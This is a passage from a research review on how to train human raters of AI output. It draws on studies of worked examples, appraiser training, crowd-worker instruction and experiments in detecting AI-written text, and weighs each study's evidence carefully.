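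Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples were less effective with *self-explanation prompts*, which ask learners to say why each step is correct, than without them. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that students who explain examples well to themselves learn more from them, and Renkl and colleagues had hoped that training in self-explanation might extend the benefits of fading to unfamiliar problems. *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction*, a post by the teacher-conference organizer Learning and the Brain, gives the researchers' suggested reason, which is that students' explanations were often poor and may have drawn on existing misconceptions. It is also possible that good explanations in the earlier studies were mostly a sign of students who would have learned well anyway.

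This result comes from comparing different studies, so it does not show that prompts are harmful in every course. Researchers who added prompts may also have chosen harder material or different students. The earlier version of the analysis found no significant difference for any of the features it examined. Still, the result is a good reason not to make trainee raters write a paragraph about every example by default. A trainee who thinks a chatbot's promise is acceptable because it sounds fair will write that down, and may become more convinced of it.

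Salden and colleagues had students identify the theorem by typing its name or choosing it from a glossary, and the program told them whether they were right. A rater could similarly choose between "the source supports every claim", "a minor detail lacks support" and "a claim the user might act on lacks support", and get an immediate correction. This takes less writing than an open question, and software can check the answer.

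### Learning from other people's mistakes

There is modest evidence for training evaluators on faulty examples, even though they spend much of their time looking for faults. Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects when students saw only correct examples than when they saw incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 effects from 42 papers and found a small advantage for erroneous examples, g = 0.136. If scores are normally distributed, the average learner who studied erroneous examples would score higher than about 55% of the comparison group.

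The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. Barbieri and colleagues looked only at mathematics and compared the effects of each kind of example across studies. Alemdag and colleagues pooled experiments in which the comparison group either studied correct examples or solved problems. Some of the small advantage they found for faulty examples (0.136) may come from the comparisons with problem solving, which is often the weaker method for beginners. Their result is therefore not a reason to replace correct examples with faulty ones.

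Alemdag and colleagues found that people learned more from erroneous examples when the materials explained the error, or prompted them to explain it, than when the materials did neither. The benefit of prompts here doesn't fit easily with the result from the mathematics meta-analysis. Perhaps prompts are more useful when there is a definite error to find, but neither meta-analysis tested that directly. For a training course, an explanation written by an expert is safer than a prompt because it doesn't depend on the trainee being right.

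In algebra, an erroneous example is a wrong solution. A rater's task is to grade, so the solution is the grade and the reasons for it, and the chatbot's answer is part of the problem. In the swimming pool item, the chatbot promised an extension that the notice didn't mention, but the item is still a correct worked example because the expert graded that answer correctly. An erroneous example would show a rater giving the same answer full marks for Support on the ground that an extension would only be fair. The advantage of correct examples in mathematics is therefore not a reason to avoid showing trainees bad AI output. If anything, it is a reason to show mostly good grading of both good and bad output, and to add an occasional bad grade, with an explanation, when many trainees make the same mistake.

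The experiments measured learning in general. Someone can get better at solving equations after seeing a wrong solution without getting better at noticing errors in other people's work. A project that wants people to notice errors has to test that skill, using some answers with new faults and some with none.

### Learners who already know the material

The best estimate of how prior knowledge changes these effects comes from a 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. It covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Learners who knew little did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those who knew a lot did better with less (d = −0.428), both medium effects. On these averages, a course that gives everybody full worked examples would set its knowledgeable trainees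 back nearly as much as it helped its novices.

The reversal was strongest in higher education, so it could well apply to evaluators, most of whom are adults. But it was weaker in languages and the humanities, where the tasks are more like judging an essay or a chatbot's tone. Learning and the Brain also points out that prior knowledge and support are both matters of degree. A trainer can't tell from the average effects for "low" and "high" knowledge at what score to stop showing examples.

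Expertise reversal also occurs when students learn through arguments rather than calculations. In *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, Leppink, Broers and colleagues (2011) compared four ways of teaching university students statistics: reading only, answering open questions, answering the questions and formulating arguments, and studying worked examples of such arguments. Students with little prior knowledge gained the most understanding from the worked arguments, while those with more knowledge gained most from composing their own. This would fit the suspicion that self-explanation fails when learners know too little to explain well. Justifying a grade is also a form of argument, so new raters might read experts' justifications at first and write their own later.

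Law students did not show the same pattern. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) taught novice and advanced students to reason about legal cases. Students received worked examples, a description of the general steps, both, or neither. Both novices and advanced students learned more from worked examples than from solving the cases themselves, although the advanced students knew significantly more to begin with. The researchers had expected that examples might stay useful for longer on less structured tasks, because such tasks take longer to master.

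Legal reasoning is closer to rubric grading than algebra is. A student has to decide which facts matter, whether they meet the terms of a rule, and how to defend a conclusion that another competent person might dispute. But this is one study, and it doesn't show that examples never become redundant in such fields. The "advanced" students may also have been advanced in law but not in this kind of exercise, which would make them partial novices by the Chartered College of Teaching's definition. Either way, the result is a reason not to take examples away from raters as soon as they pass the easy items. Raters may have mastered the rule about invented facts and still need help deciding whether a blunt answer is unkind.

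### Trying before being taught

Many teachers would object that this help comes too early. In *productive failure*, an approach developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students first attempt a problem they have not learned to solve, and usually get it wrong. A teacher then explains the correct method, building on their attempts. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies and 166 comparisons, reports an advantage of g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) for putting the problem before the instruction. The advantage was between 0.37 and 0.58 when courses closely followed the principles of productive failure.

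This is strong evidence against a rule that examples must always come first. It doesn't support leaving learners to work things out alone, because both groups received instruction and only the order differed. In many worked-example experiments, the comparison group solved problems without a full explanation afterward. A rater who takes a practice quiz and sees only a final score is in a similar position, so the findings on productive failure don't support that kind of quiz.

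Little evidence supports the advice to help students during their first attempt. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, reports that extra guidance at this stage made no significant difference. The explanation after the attempt seems to be the most important part for a trainer to include.

Renkl and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which learners tried a problem before seeing an example. In one, on medical diagnosis, learners gained more from watching a model of expert reasoning if they had already tried to solve a case. In the other, on calculating interest, students who solved a problem before each example learned more than students who only read examples. The second study shows that including problems helps, but not that they should come first. The diagnosis study is more relevant to evaluators, who also have to weigh evidence and commit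 to a judgment.

Whether trainees should see an example before or after trying a problem probably depends on what they have to learn. Productive failure, where the problem comes first, aims mainly at understanding a concept and applying it in new settings, whereas most worked-example experiments teach a procedure. Showing an example first is the more direct way to teach raters the steps for checking claims against a source. To teach them why a correct answer can still mislead, a trainer could have them score two such answers, compare their reasons and only then read the expert's grading. The clinical trainees in the project by Badawi and colleagues did something similar when they coded a set of responses before the workshop, although they had already studied the manual. Nobody has compared the two orders on AI raters, so matching the order to the learning goal in this way is only a reasonable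 guess.

### Using the results to train evaluators

Researchers have also tried expert examples on crowd workers, whose work is closer to an evaluator's than a student's is. The findings from students should carry over best to routine checks, such as matching claims to a source, and less well to judgments of taste or opinion. They are a poor guide for training red-teamers, because red-teamers have to find many different failures. A method that reliably improves near transfer could just teach them to repeat the attacks they have studied.

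Alternating examples with practice is the easiest method to carry over because it only requires reordering existing material and doesn't depend on any particular theory of working memory. Adaptive fading takes more care because raters can guess. The Phoenix students had to calculate a number, so a correct answer was good evidence that they understood the step. A rater choosing between two outputs has a 50% chance of being right by luck, so if one correct choice were enough to remove a step, half of the people who understood nothing would advance. Requiring three correct choices in a row would reduce this to 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), as would requiring one correct choice and the correct reason from a list of four (0.5 × 0.25). The list of reasons takes fewer items and lets the trainer see what the rater misunderstood.

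Tracking a trainee's progress on each criterion separately, as Salden and colleagues did with each theorem, would also suit a rubric. A trainee who scores Completeness correctly but misses unsupported promises could keep seeing worked reasoning for Support while scoring Completeness without it. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 came from a geometry program, so a rating project would have to find its own.

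The weak results on far transfer are the most important limit. If a course trains raters to spot promises missing from a notice and then tests them on the same fault, most will probably pass. They may still overlook an answer that contains only true statements but leaves out the one condition that disqualifies the user. At least part of the final test should therefore use kinds of fault that did not appear in the examples, and that part should be scored separately so that good results on familiar faults are not mistaken for skill at finding new ones.

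## Experiments on training appraisers and crowd workers

Like a rater, a manager appraising an employee observes a performance, compares it with a standard and chooses a score. Crowd workers, whom companies and researchers hire online for short tasks, label images and text for AI developers. Experiments on these two groups are therefore a closer guide to training evaluators than experiments on algebra students. They are still an indirect guide, because most of the "appraisers" were students watching videos, and among the hired workers only those in an IBM study worked on a chatbot's answers.

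### From warning about errors to teaching a standard

Early courses for appraisers warned them about common errors such as *halo*, letting a good overall impression raise every score, and *leniency*, scoring everybody too high. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, noted that such courses had reduced these errors but had virtually no effect on accuracy.

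Warning appraisers about halo can make their scores less accurate, because they learn which pattern to avoid but not what performance deserves each score. Suppose a manager deserves 6 out of 7 for resolving conflict, 6 for motivating staff and 5 for building rapport. An appraiser who has been warned about halo may spread the scores out to 6, 4 and 3. These no longer look like halo, but two of them are now two points too low. A rater who has heard that people favor long chatbot answers could make the same mistake by marking down a long answer that deserves to win.

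*Frame-of-reference training*, which the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters what each score means. Pulakos used it to prepare students to rate managers on video, each of whom was talking with a problem subordinate. The students had to score five aspects of the conversation on seven-point scales. The course took 90 minutes:

1. The trainer explained that a job has several dimensions and that raters should watch for behavior relevant to each.
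2. The students received the rating scales and definitions, and discussed what each dimension meant.
3. The trainer described specific behaviors and explained which would earn a manager a 7, a 5 or a 2.
4. The students watched and scored two managers.
5. After each video, the group discussed its scores and the trainer gave the correct ones.

The correct scores came from experts who had studied scripts of the videos. The students then scored six more managers without help. A comparison group had spent the 90 minutes on an unrelated role play.

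Pulakos also trained some of the 144 students to observe instead of evaluate. They memorized a list of behaviors, wrote it out from memory, and practiced keeping a mental count of how often each one occurred. In every group, half the students later scored the managers on the seven-point scales and half reported how often each behavior had occurred. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate scores, followed by observation training and then no training. Only observation training made the counts more accurate. A project should therefore train people on the form they will use. Raters who count the unsupported claims in an answer need practice in finding them, and may gain little from discussing what separates a 2 from a 1. *Teaching raters to see* (2026), a paper on assessment in the health professions, similarly distinguishes picking out relevant behavior from turning it into a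 score.

Researchers measure trained raters' accuracy against experts' scores, but they do so in different ways. Suppose experts give three managers 6, 4 and 2. One rater gives them 5, 3 and 1, and another gives them 6, 3 and 3. The first rater is always a point too low but has a perfect correlation with the experts. The second is closer on average but gives the last two managers the same score. The first rater would be better for preference labeling, where only the order matters.

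*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis, compared frame-of-reference training with error training and two other kinds. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies. The average effect of frame-of-reference training on accuracy was d = 0.83 in the first and d = 0.50 in the second. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater did better than about 80% of untrained raters by the earlier estimate and 69% by the later one. Early experiments in a field often give larger effects than later ones, so 0.50 is the safer figure. The size of the benefit also depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a correlation measure, which reflects how well raters tell good performances from poor ones.

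### Definitions, practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines definitions and examples with practice and feedback, so its average effect doesn't show which part helps. *Rater training*, a 2017 study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested the parts separately. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Teaching raters about accurate rating made them agree more with one another, but no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. A project that measured only agreement would therefore have credited this teaching instead of the practice and feedback.

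An earlier experiment, Cesare and Dickinson's *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy* (1995), found nearly the opposite. It randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, a method called cognitive modeling, or only basic instructions. Students in each group got zero, one or three practice videos. The next day, they all rated seven people in videotaped role plays. Students with frame-of-reference training rated most accurately, and extra practice did not help.

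The design makes this result less surprising. Students who had only basic instructions practiced without learning the correct scores, so they could not correct their mistakes. Students on the frame-of-reference course watched a demonstration video before any practice and were shown the correct scores and the behavior that justified them. That video was close to a worked example of rating, and the course took three and a half hours even without practice. The experiment therefore tested whether practice improves on a long course that already includes a scored example. With only 11 students in each of the nine combinations, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

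Cognitive modeling was even closer to a worked example. An expert watched the video with the students and thought aloud while noting behaviors and reaching a score. Students later explained their own ratings the same way. This method most reduced the share of relevant behaviors that students missed, but frame-of-reference training produced more accurate scores. An evaluation project could use both, with an expert thinking aloud to show where an answer goes wrong and a set of scored examples to show how much each fault should lower the score.

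There is much less evidence from workplaces than from laboratories. Managers may have to explain a low score to a colleague, a consequence that students rating strangers on video don't face. Workplaces also rarely have expert scores to check ratings against. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested several kinds of training on students and employees, but included only 42 employees. In medical education, *Workplace-based assessment* (2012) describes the results of rater training as often disappointing. It suggests that many courses explain how to use a form but ignore assessors' existing ideas about good performance. It recommends frame-of-reference training, partly because assessors discuss those ideas openly, and cites two successful uses in the field.

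Chatbot raters are in some ways easier to train than managers, because they don't usually know whose work they are judging and a project can write gold items. But the method teaches every rater the same standard, so it suits only questions the designers are entitled to settle.

### Five ways to prepare people for web searches

Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues made the fullest comparison of training methods for crowd workers in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2016). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find answers that usually took several searches, such as the three-word name of a freeway. Workers had to record each step as well as the answer.

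Everyone who stayed to the end answered the same five test questions. One group started on them immediately. The other four groups first spent time on two training questions:

- The *extra tasks* group answered them like any other questions, without feedback.
- The *gold tasks* group answered them, then saw the correct answer and an expert's full solution.
- The *expert examples* group only read the expert's solutions, and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on.
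- The *peer validation* group checked solutions by other workers, answering questions about their quality.

| | Started | Reached the test | Finished | Test accuracy | Training pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 397 | 53% | 38% | 0.48 | $0 |
| Extra tasks | 372 | 25% | 19% | 0.54 | $2.43 |
| Gold tasks | 372 | 26% | 19% | 0.51 | $2.44 |
| Expert examples | 362 | 52% | 39% | 0.61 | $0.20 |
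| Peer validation | 369 | 44% | 29% | 0.55 | $1.00 |

Expert examples gave the highest accuracy at the lowest price. Workers seem to have read both examples in about two minutes, after subtracting the time they spent on the test, whereas the gold tasks took about 20. For 100 trained workers to reach the end, a project would need to start with about 260 people if it used examples, or about 520 if it used gold tasks. The $0.20 excludes the expert's time, but an expert has to write the solutions only once, and the gold tasks used the same solutions.

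Accuracy was measured only for people who reached the test, so dropout could have distorted the comparisons. The comparison between examples and no training is the safest, because almost the same share of each group reached the test. The groups could still have lost different kinds of people, but there is no obvious sign of it, and the 0.13 difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The comparison between extra tasks and gold tasks is also fairly safe, because workers left both groups at the same rate. In that comparison, seeing the expert's solution brought no visible benefit.

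Comparing either of those two groups with untrained workers is much riskier. Suppose half of the untrained workers who reached the test were persistent and averaged 0.53, while the other half were less persistent and averaged 0.43. If 20 minutes of training drove away workers like the second half and taught nobody anything, the rest would still average 0.53, more than the gold group's 0.51. The small gains from extra tasks and gold tasks might therefore involve no learning. The best workers may also have left for better-paid work, in which case the training helped more than the measured gains indicate.

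The same uncertainty affects the comparison between examples and gold tasks. If persistent workers are also better searchers, the gold group had an advantage and still did worse, so the true benefit of examples is larger than 0.10. If the best workers left, the benefit is smaller. Workers who finished averaged 0.61 with examples and 0.52 with gold tasks, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors based on the published standard deviations. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, though dropout might. The difference between expert examples and peer validation was not significant.

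The examples may have done more to make workers careful than to improve their search skills. The expert's solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long, and workers who read them wrote longer solutions and spent more time on each question than untrained workers did. When Doroudi and colleagues asked workers to rate the training, they gave it 4.08 out of 5 for understanding the task but only 3.25 for improving their search ability. Such training would still be useful to a project whose raters check facts too quickly.

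The gold tasks failed as training, but workers who did them were the least likely to make one common mistake, which was to stop too soon and submit the answer to an intermediate step. On an easy question where this was one of the few ways to go wrong, they did best of all the groups, scoring 0.84. On the freeway question, which had no tempting intermediate answer, they scored 0.26, well below the untrained workers' 0.43. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that they looked at the expert's solution only to see what they had got wrong and ignored the rest of the method. Workers who got a training question right may also have decided that they were doing well enough. The researchers suggest asking people how the expert's approach differed from their own, a question that an evaluation project could easily add to its practice quiz.

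### Learning from other workers' solutions

Because experts are expensive and some projects have none, Doroudi and colleagues looked at which peer solutions were most useful for workers to validate. Of the features they tried, only the solution's length predicted how well a worker did afterward. Whether the solution reached the correct answer made no clear difference.

They tested this in a second experiment with 310 to 330 people starting in each group. One group read the expert examples, another validated randomly chosen peer solutions, and a third validated one solution of under 800 characters followed by one of at least 800. The groups' accuracies were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.59 respectively, and the differences were not significant. Choosing solutions by length may have made validation as effective as reading expert examples, but validating random solutions was nearly as effective.

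The paper also claims that filtered peer solutions can be more effective than expert examples. The claim is based on 34 workers from the third group, who happened to get a first solution of 500 to 800 characters and a second of at least 1,000, and whose accuracy was 0.69. The workers had not chosen these solutions, which makes the result more credible, but the researchers picked the length cut-offs after the experiment. Confirming the claim would take a new experiment with the cut-offs fixed beforehand.

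Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill (2019), in *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, later tried peer examples on a different task, writing reviews that compared two similar products. One or two random examples did not significantly improve later reviews, but examples of high enough quality significantly improved work on a similar task. Some high-quality examples still helped more than others, so a project's best work may not be its best teaching material.

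Length is unlikely to be a good filter for choosing examples to train evaluators, because a long justification of a grade may just be padded, while a long record of a search shows more of the method. Correctness also matters more in grading than in search. Someone can learn a useful search strategy from a solution that went wrong at the end, but a rater who studies a wrong grade without knowing it is wrong learns the wrong standard. A project without experts could still collect raters' justifications, have several people check the grades, and test which justifications help new raters most.

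### Clear rules, similar examples and goals

Some improvements don't require a training course. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to decide whether 100 building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group received a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another received rules that prohibited steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm, and required ramps to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail. A third received the same rules without the 2 cm limit or the handrail requirement. Half the people in each group could earn a £3 bonus, on top of £4.50 base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

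People given the full rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% for those given incomplete rules and 74.9% for those given the standard. The full rules added about 11 percentage points over the standard. The paper also gives this gain as 13 points and, in one caption, 24, but the group averages support neither figure. The bonus, worth two-thirds of the basic pay, added only about 2 points.

The comparison favored the rules because the researchers had used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone working from the general standard could reasonably have accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail and been marked wrong. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules came from German building codes, that people who had them still made errors, and that differing interpretations are undesirable in accessibility. That is a fair defense if the aim is to apply a code. The 11 points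 then reflect the benefit of telling people what the code requires, and they don't show that rules make anyone better at judging difficult entrances. Evaluation projects with a definite standard should write all of it down, since leaving out a few details lost nearly all of the benefit.

Rules can't cover every case, and a few general examples may not resemble the item a rater is judging. *DEXA* (Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues, 2020) showed crowd workers examples chosen for each item. The workers highlighted phrases in medical trial reports that described the participants, treatments or outcomes. For each sentence, software found the three most similar sentences that experts had already labeled and displayed them alongside. These workers' agreement with the experts (kappa) averaged 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only general instructions and examples.

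That difference is large but hard to interpret. Zlabinger and colleagues compared labels from 26 new workers with labels that other researchers had collected earlier from 403 workers, using a different interface. Because they did not randomly assign workers to the two methods, the new workers may simply have been better. When the new workers said an example had been useful for a sentence, their labels agreed more closely with the experts' labels, but those sentences may also have been easier.

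The similar examples stayed on the screen throughout, so it is unclear whether workers learned anything that would last without them. This matters mainly if raters will later face unfamiliar material for which the project has no examples. In AI evaluation, similar examples can also mislead raters. Two chatbot answers may both promise a membership extension, and the software may match them as nearly identical, when only one of the source notices mentions one. A rater who copied the grade from the example would grade the other answer wrongly. The project took a precaution worth copying by dividing the expert-labeled reports into separate sets for examples and testing, so that no worker saw a test item's answer.

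Goals take even less effort to add, but they seem to do little. Rechkemmer and Yin (2020), in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting*, taught 659 workers to judge which of two meals contained more fat, fiber, protein or carbohydrate. After the lessons, workers could do up to ten practice questions with explanations. Six groups had a goal, which was either to reach a target score, to learn particular things, or to do a target number of practice questions, and was set by either the researchers or the worker. A seventh group had no goal. The type of goal affected how much people felt they had learned, but goals did not significantly affect how much they actually learned, or their accuracy two days or a week later.

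Workers who did at least five practice questions learned more than those who did fewer, but this doesn't show that practice caused the difference. When Rechkemmer and Yin told people to aim for nine questions, they practiced more but did not learn significantly more. Among workers who did all ten questions, those with the assigned target improved by 1.01 questions out of 12, compared with 1.22 for those with a different goal or none. People who choose to practice may be more interested to begin with, and those trying to meet a target may hurry through the explanations.

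### Feedback from the people who set the task

Raters who get only written explanations can't ask questions about them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators who could talk to the researchers with annotators who couldn't. The annotators, at IBM, built test conversations for chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. They wrote the questions, marked which retrieved passages were relevant, and corrected the chatbot's answers. This work is partly creative, but evaluators also check answers against their sources.

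Seven annotators at IBM could message or meet the researchers whenever they needed to. Another 40 worked for an outside company, and all questions and feedback went through its representative. In a pilot, the two groups' conversations were equally short and easy. After feedback on the pilot, the groups separated:

| | Pilot, outside | Pilot, IBM | Main task, outside | Main task, IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
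| Questions per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Reviewers later accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's, even though the outside company had already rejected some of its own.

The groups' similar results in the pilot are the best evidence that direct feedback helped, because a difference in general ability might have shown up there. But the groups also differed in ways that could matter more once the task became harder. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour and the outside annotators per accepted conversation, which gave the outside group a reason to write short ones. The IBM annotators mostly had more experience, and they took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, compared with 30 to 45 for the outside group. They also reviewed the conversations,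 so they were judging their own group's work as well as the other's. Much of the gap in the table comes from the length of the conversations. The IBM annotators corrected 7.0 answers per conversation and the outside group 3.0, but per question the difference was much smaller, at 0.92 and 0.71.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. Its most useful result for other projects may be that the problems IBM's annotators raised in conversation were the same ones that spoiled the outside group's work. The researchers therefore used those conversations to improve the written guide and videos for everybody. A company that can't speak to most of its raters can likewise talk to a handful and use what it learns to improve the instructions for all of them.

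### Examples for searching, practice for scoring

In the web search experiment, reading expert examples worked better than practicing with gold answers. In the 2017 appraisal study, practice and feedback improved accuracy while instruction did not. These results look contradictory, but the two kinds of experiment differed in almost every respect:

| | Web search | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an answer by any route | Place a performance on a fixed scale |
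| Length of training | About 2 minutes for examples, 20 for gold tasks | 90 minutes to several hours in the courses described above |
| Measure of accuracy | Share of new questions answered correctly | Closeness to experts' scores |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the task. An appraiser who gives a manager 5 for rapport and learns that experts gave 3 can apply the correction directly to the next manager, because the scale and the dimensions are the same. A searcher who learns that the answer was a particular freeway learns nothing about the next question. The searcher needs the expert's method, and has to read a long solution to find it. Searchers in the gold group could skip the solution.

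A rater who scores everyone a point too high can become much more accurate by learning to subtract a point. A single correction like this isn't possible when every question has a different answer. Appraisal courses also usually include a trainer and a group discussion, which make the feedback harder to ignore than a solution on a web page.

The appraisal studies didn't compare practice against good examples as the search experiment did. The 2017 researchers found that practice and feedback improved accuracy and that general content did not. Cesare and Dickinson came closer to a direct comparison. In their experiment, more practice did not help people who had already seen a scored example with reasons. Neither result shows that practice should replace examples.

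Grading outputs against a rubric is more like appraisal, so new graders should probably score many items and learn the correct score and the reason for it after each one. Checking facts is more like web search, so an expert's record of a full check is a better starting point. Many evaluation tasks involve both skills and call for both kinds of training. For example, a rater judging a chatbot's legal advice may have to find out whether a cited case exists and then decide how many points to deduct if it doesn't.

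## Experiments on training people to judge AI output

Researchers have run only a few experiments on training people to judge AI output. Most of them asked people to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text, which evaluators rarely have to do. The task is convenient because the researchers always know the right answer, but recognizing AI text is a different skill from grading its quality. A rater may be sure that a model wrote a recipe and still not notice a missing ingredient. These experiments are mainly useful as evidence of how much people learn from examples and feedback when the material comes from a model.

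### Three practice texts

The best-known experiment, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), used models that are now long out of date. Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read five passages from stories, local news or recipes, and rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written text came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but only 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it came from GPT-3, its successor.

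Many of the workers looked for the wrong things. Nearly half of their comments on GPT-3's text were about form, such as grammar, spelling and style, although GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Others underestimated what a machine could write. One worker decided that a GPT-3 story must be by a human because its pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

Clark and colleagues then tried three short trainings on 1,170 new workers. One group read instructions, which recommended looking for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another did three practice rounds, guessing who wrote a text and then seeing the answer with a short explanation. A third did the same with pairs of texts, one human and one machine-written. These are the results, averaged over stories, news and recipes:

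| Training | Pay per worker | Accuracy | Machine texts recognized | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 39% | 49% |
| Practice examples | $1.75 | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Paired comparisons | $2.25 | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Only the practice examples made a significant difference overall (d = 0.25), and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Each worker judged five passages, so the training produced about one more correct answer for every four workers, at a cost of roughly $2 in extra pay. The training would be much better value for raters who went on to judge hundreds of items, if the benefit lasted, but Clark and colleagues did not test whether it did. The untrained workers also came from the earlier experiment, so differences in who signed up could partly explain a gain this small.

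The practice examples did more than make workers more suspicious. Assuming half the texts were machine-written, the share of machine texts they recognized rose by 14 percentage points, while the share of human texts they wrongly suspected rose only from about 35% to 39%. Workers also paid more attention to meaning, and the share of their comments about content doubled to 50%. Worryingly, the share of "definitely" answers rose by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 5.

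Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tried the same method with a better comparison group. All 252 British participants practiced on three replies to health questions, but only 127 were told whether they had been right and shown notes on signs of AI writing, such as repeated phrases or "possible" and "may" in the same sentence. Everyone then judged three more replies, each written by either a medical professional on Reddit or GPT-3.5. The training had no detectable effect, and neither did living with the health condition in question.

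This doesn't contradict the earlier result. With only about 380 judgments in each group, the margin of error on the difference is around 7 percentage points, so Shulman and colleagues could easily have missed a 5-point gain. Together, the two experiments suggest that three explained examples help a little at best.

### Feedback after every pair

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people far more practice. They randomly assigned 254 native Czech speakers, with an average age of 24, to two groups. Everyone saw 20 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, one passage came from a real Czech text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants tried to pick the human passage and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned the correct answer after each pair, without any explanation, while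 the other saw its results only at the end.

People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who didn't, excluding three pairs used as attention checks. Some of this gap could come from effort, since seeing a result after every answer makes a dull task more like a game. But the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and did not rise in the other group, which looks more like learning. The 65.1% average includes the early pairs, so it probably understates how well the feedback group was doing by the end.

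Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 and 4.3. Without feedback, however, people were more likely to be wrong when they felt surer, and when they rated their confidence at 7 they were right less than half the time. With feedback, more confident answers tended to be more accurate, although this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Feedback therefore clearly removed a false sense of certainty, but it is less clear that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy. This matters for a project that sends only its raters' least confident judgments for a second opinion, because it relies on confident judgments being more accurate.

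The Czech results also show that recognizing AI text is separate from judging its quality. Participants found GPT-4o's passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. Feedback weakened that assumption but did not change which passages they found readable, as the two groups gave similar answers to that question.

The three experiments differed greatly in how much practice they offered:

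| | Clark and colleagues, practice examples | Shulman and colleagues | Milička and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with answers | 3 texts | 3 replies | 19 pairs before the last trial |
| Explanations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scored judgments per person | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Accuracy, untrained and trained | 50% and 55% | No detectable difference | 55% and 65% |

By their last trial, people in the Czech feedback group had seen the answers for 38 passages, while the workers in the other study had practiced on only three texts. This is probably the main reason the Czech group learned more. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) offers some support. Its participants could not tell AI-written news from human-written news overall, but their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgments before falling after about 30. People who practiced on only three texts would stop well before most of that improvement.

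Nobody has varied the amount of practice while keeping everything else the same. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone. Their AI passages also came from one model with one prompt, so participants may have learned GPT-4o's habits. In one example, the narrator loves mushrooms, then their smell, shape and colors, and then the way they appear after rain. A reader could learn to spot that repetition within a few pairs, then struggle with text from a model that avoids it.

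### People who write with AI

Some people recognize AI text well without any formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five freelancers to label 60 articles as human or AI-written. Half were written by GPT-4o. Four freelancers did not use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth freelancer's, and they did about as well as the fifth.

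On these 60 articles, the five experienced users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. The inexperienced group caught 56.7% and mistook about 52%. Russell and colleagues then showed the experienced users 240 more articles, including some by newer models and some that a model had reworded to avoid detection. The five were not told which articles they were getting wrong, yet their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

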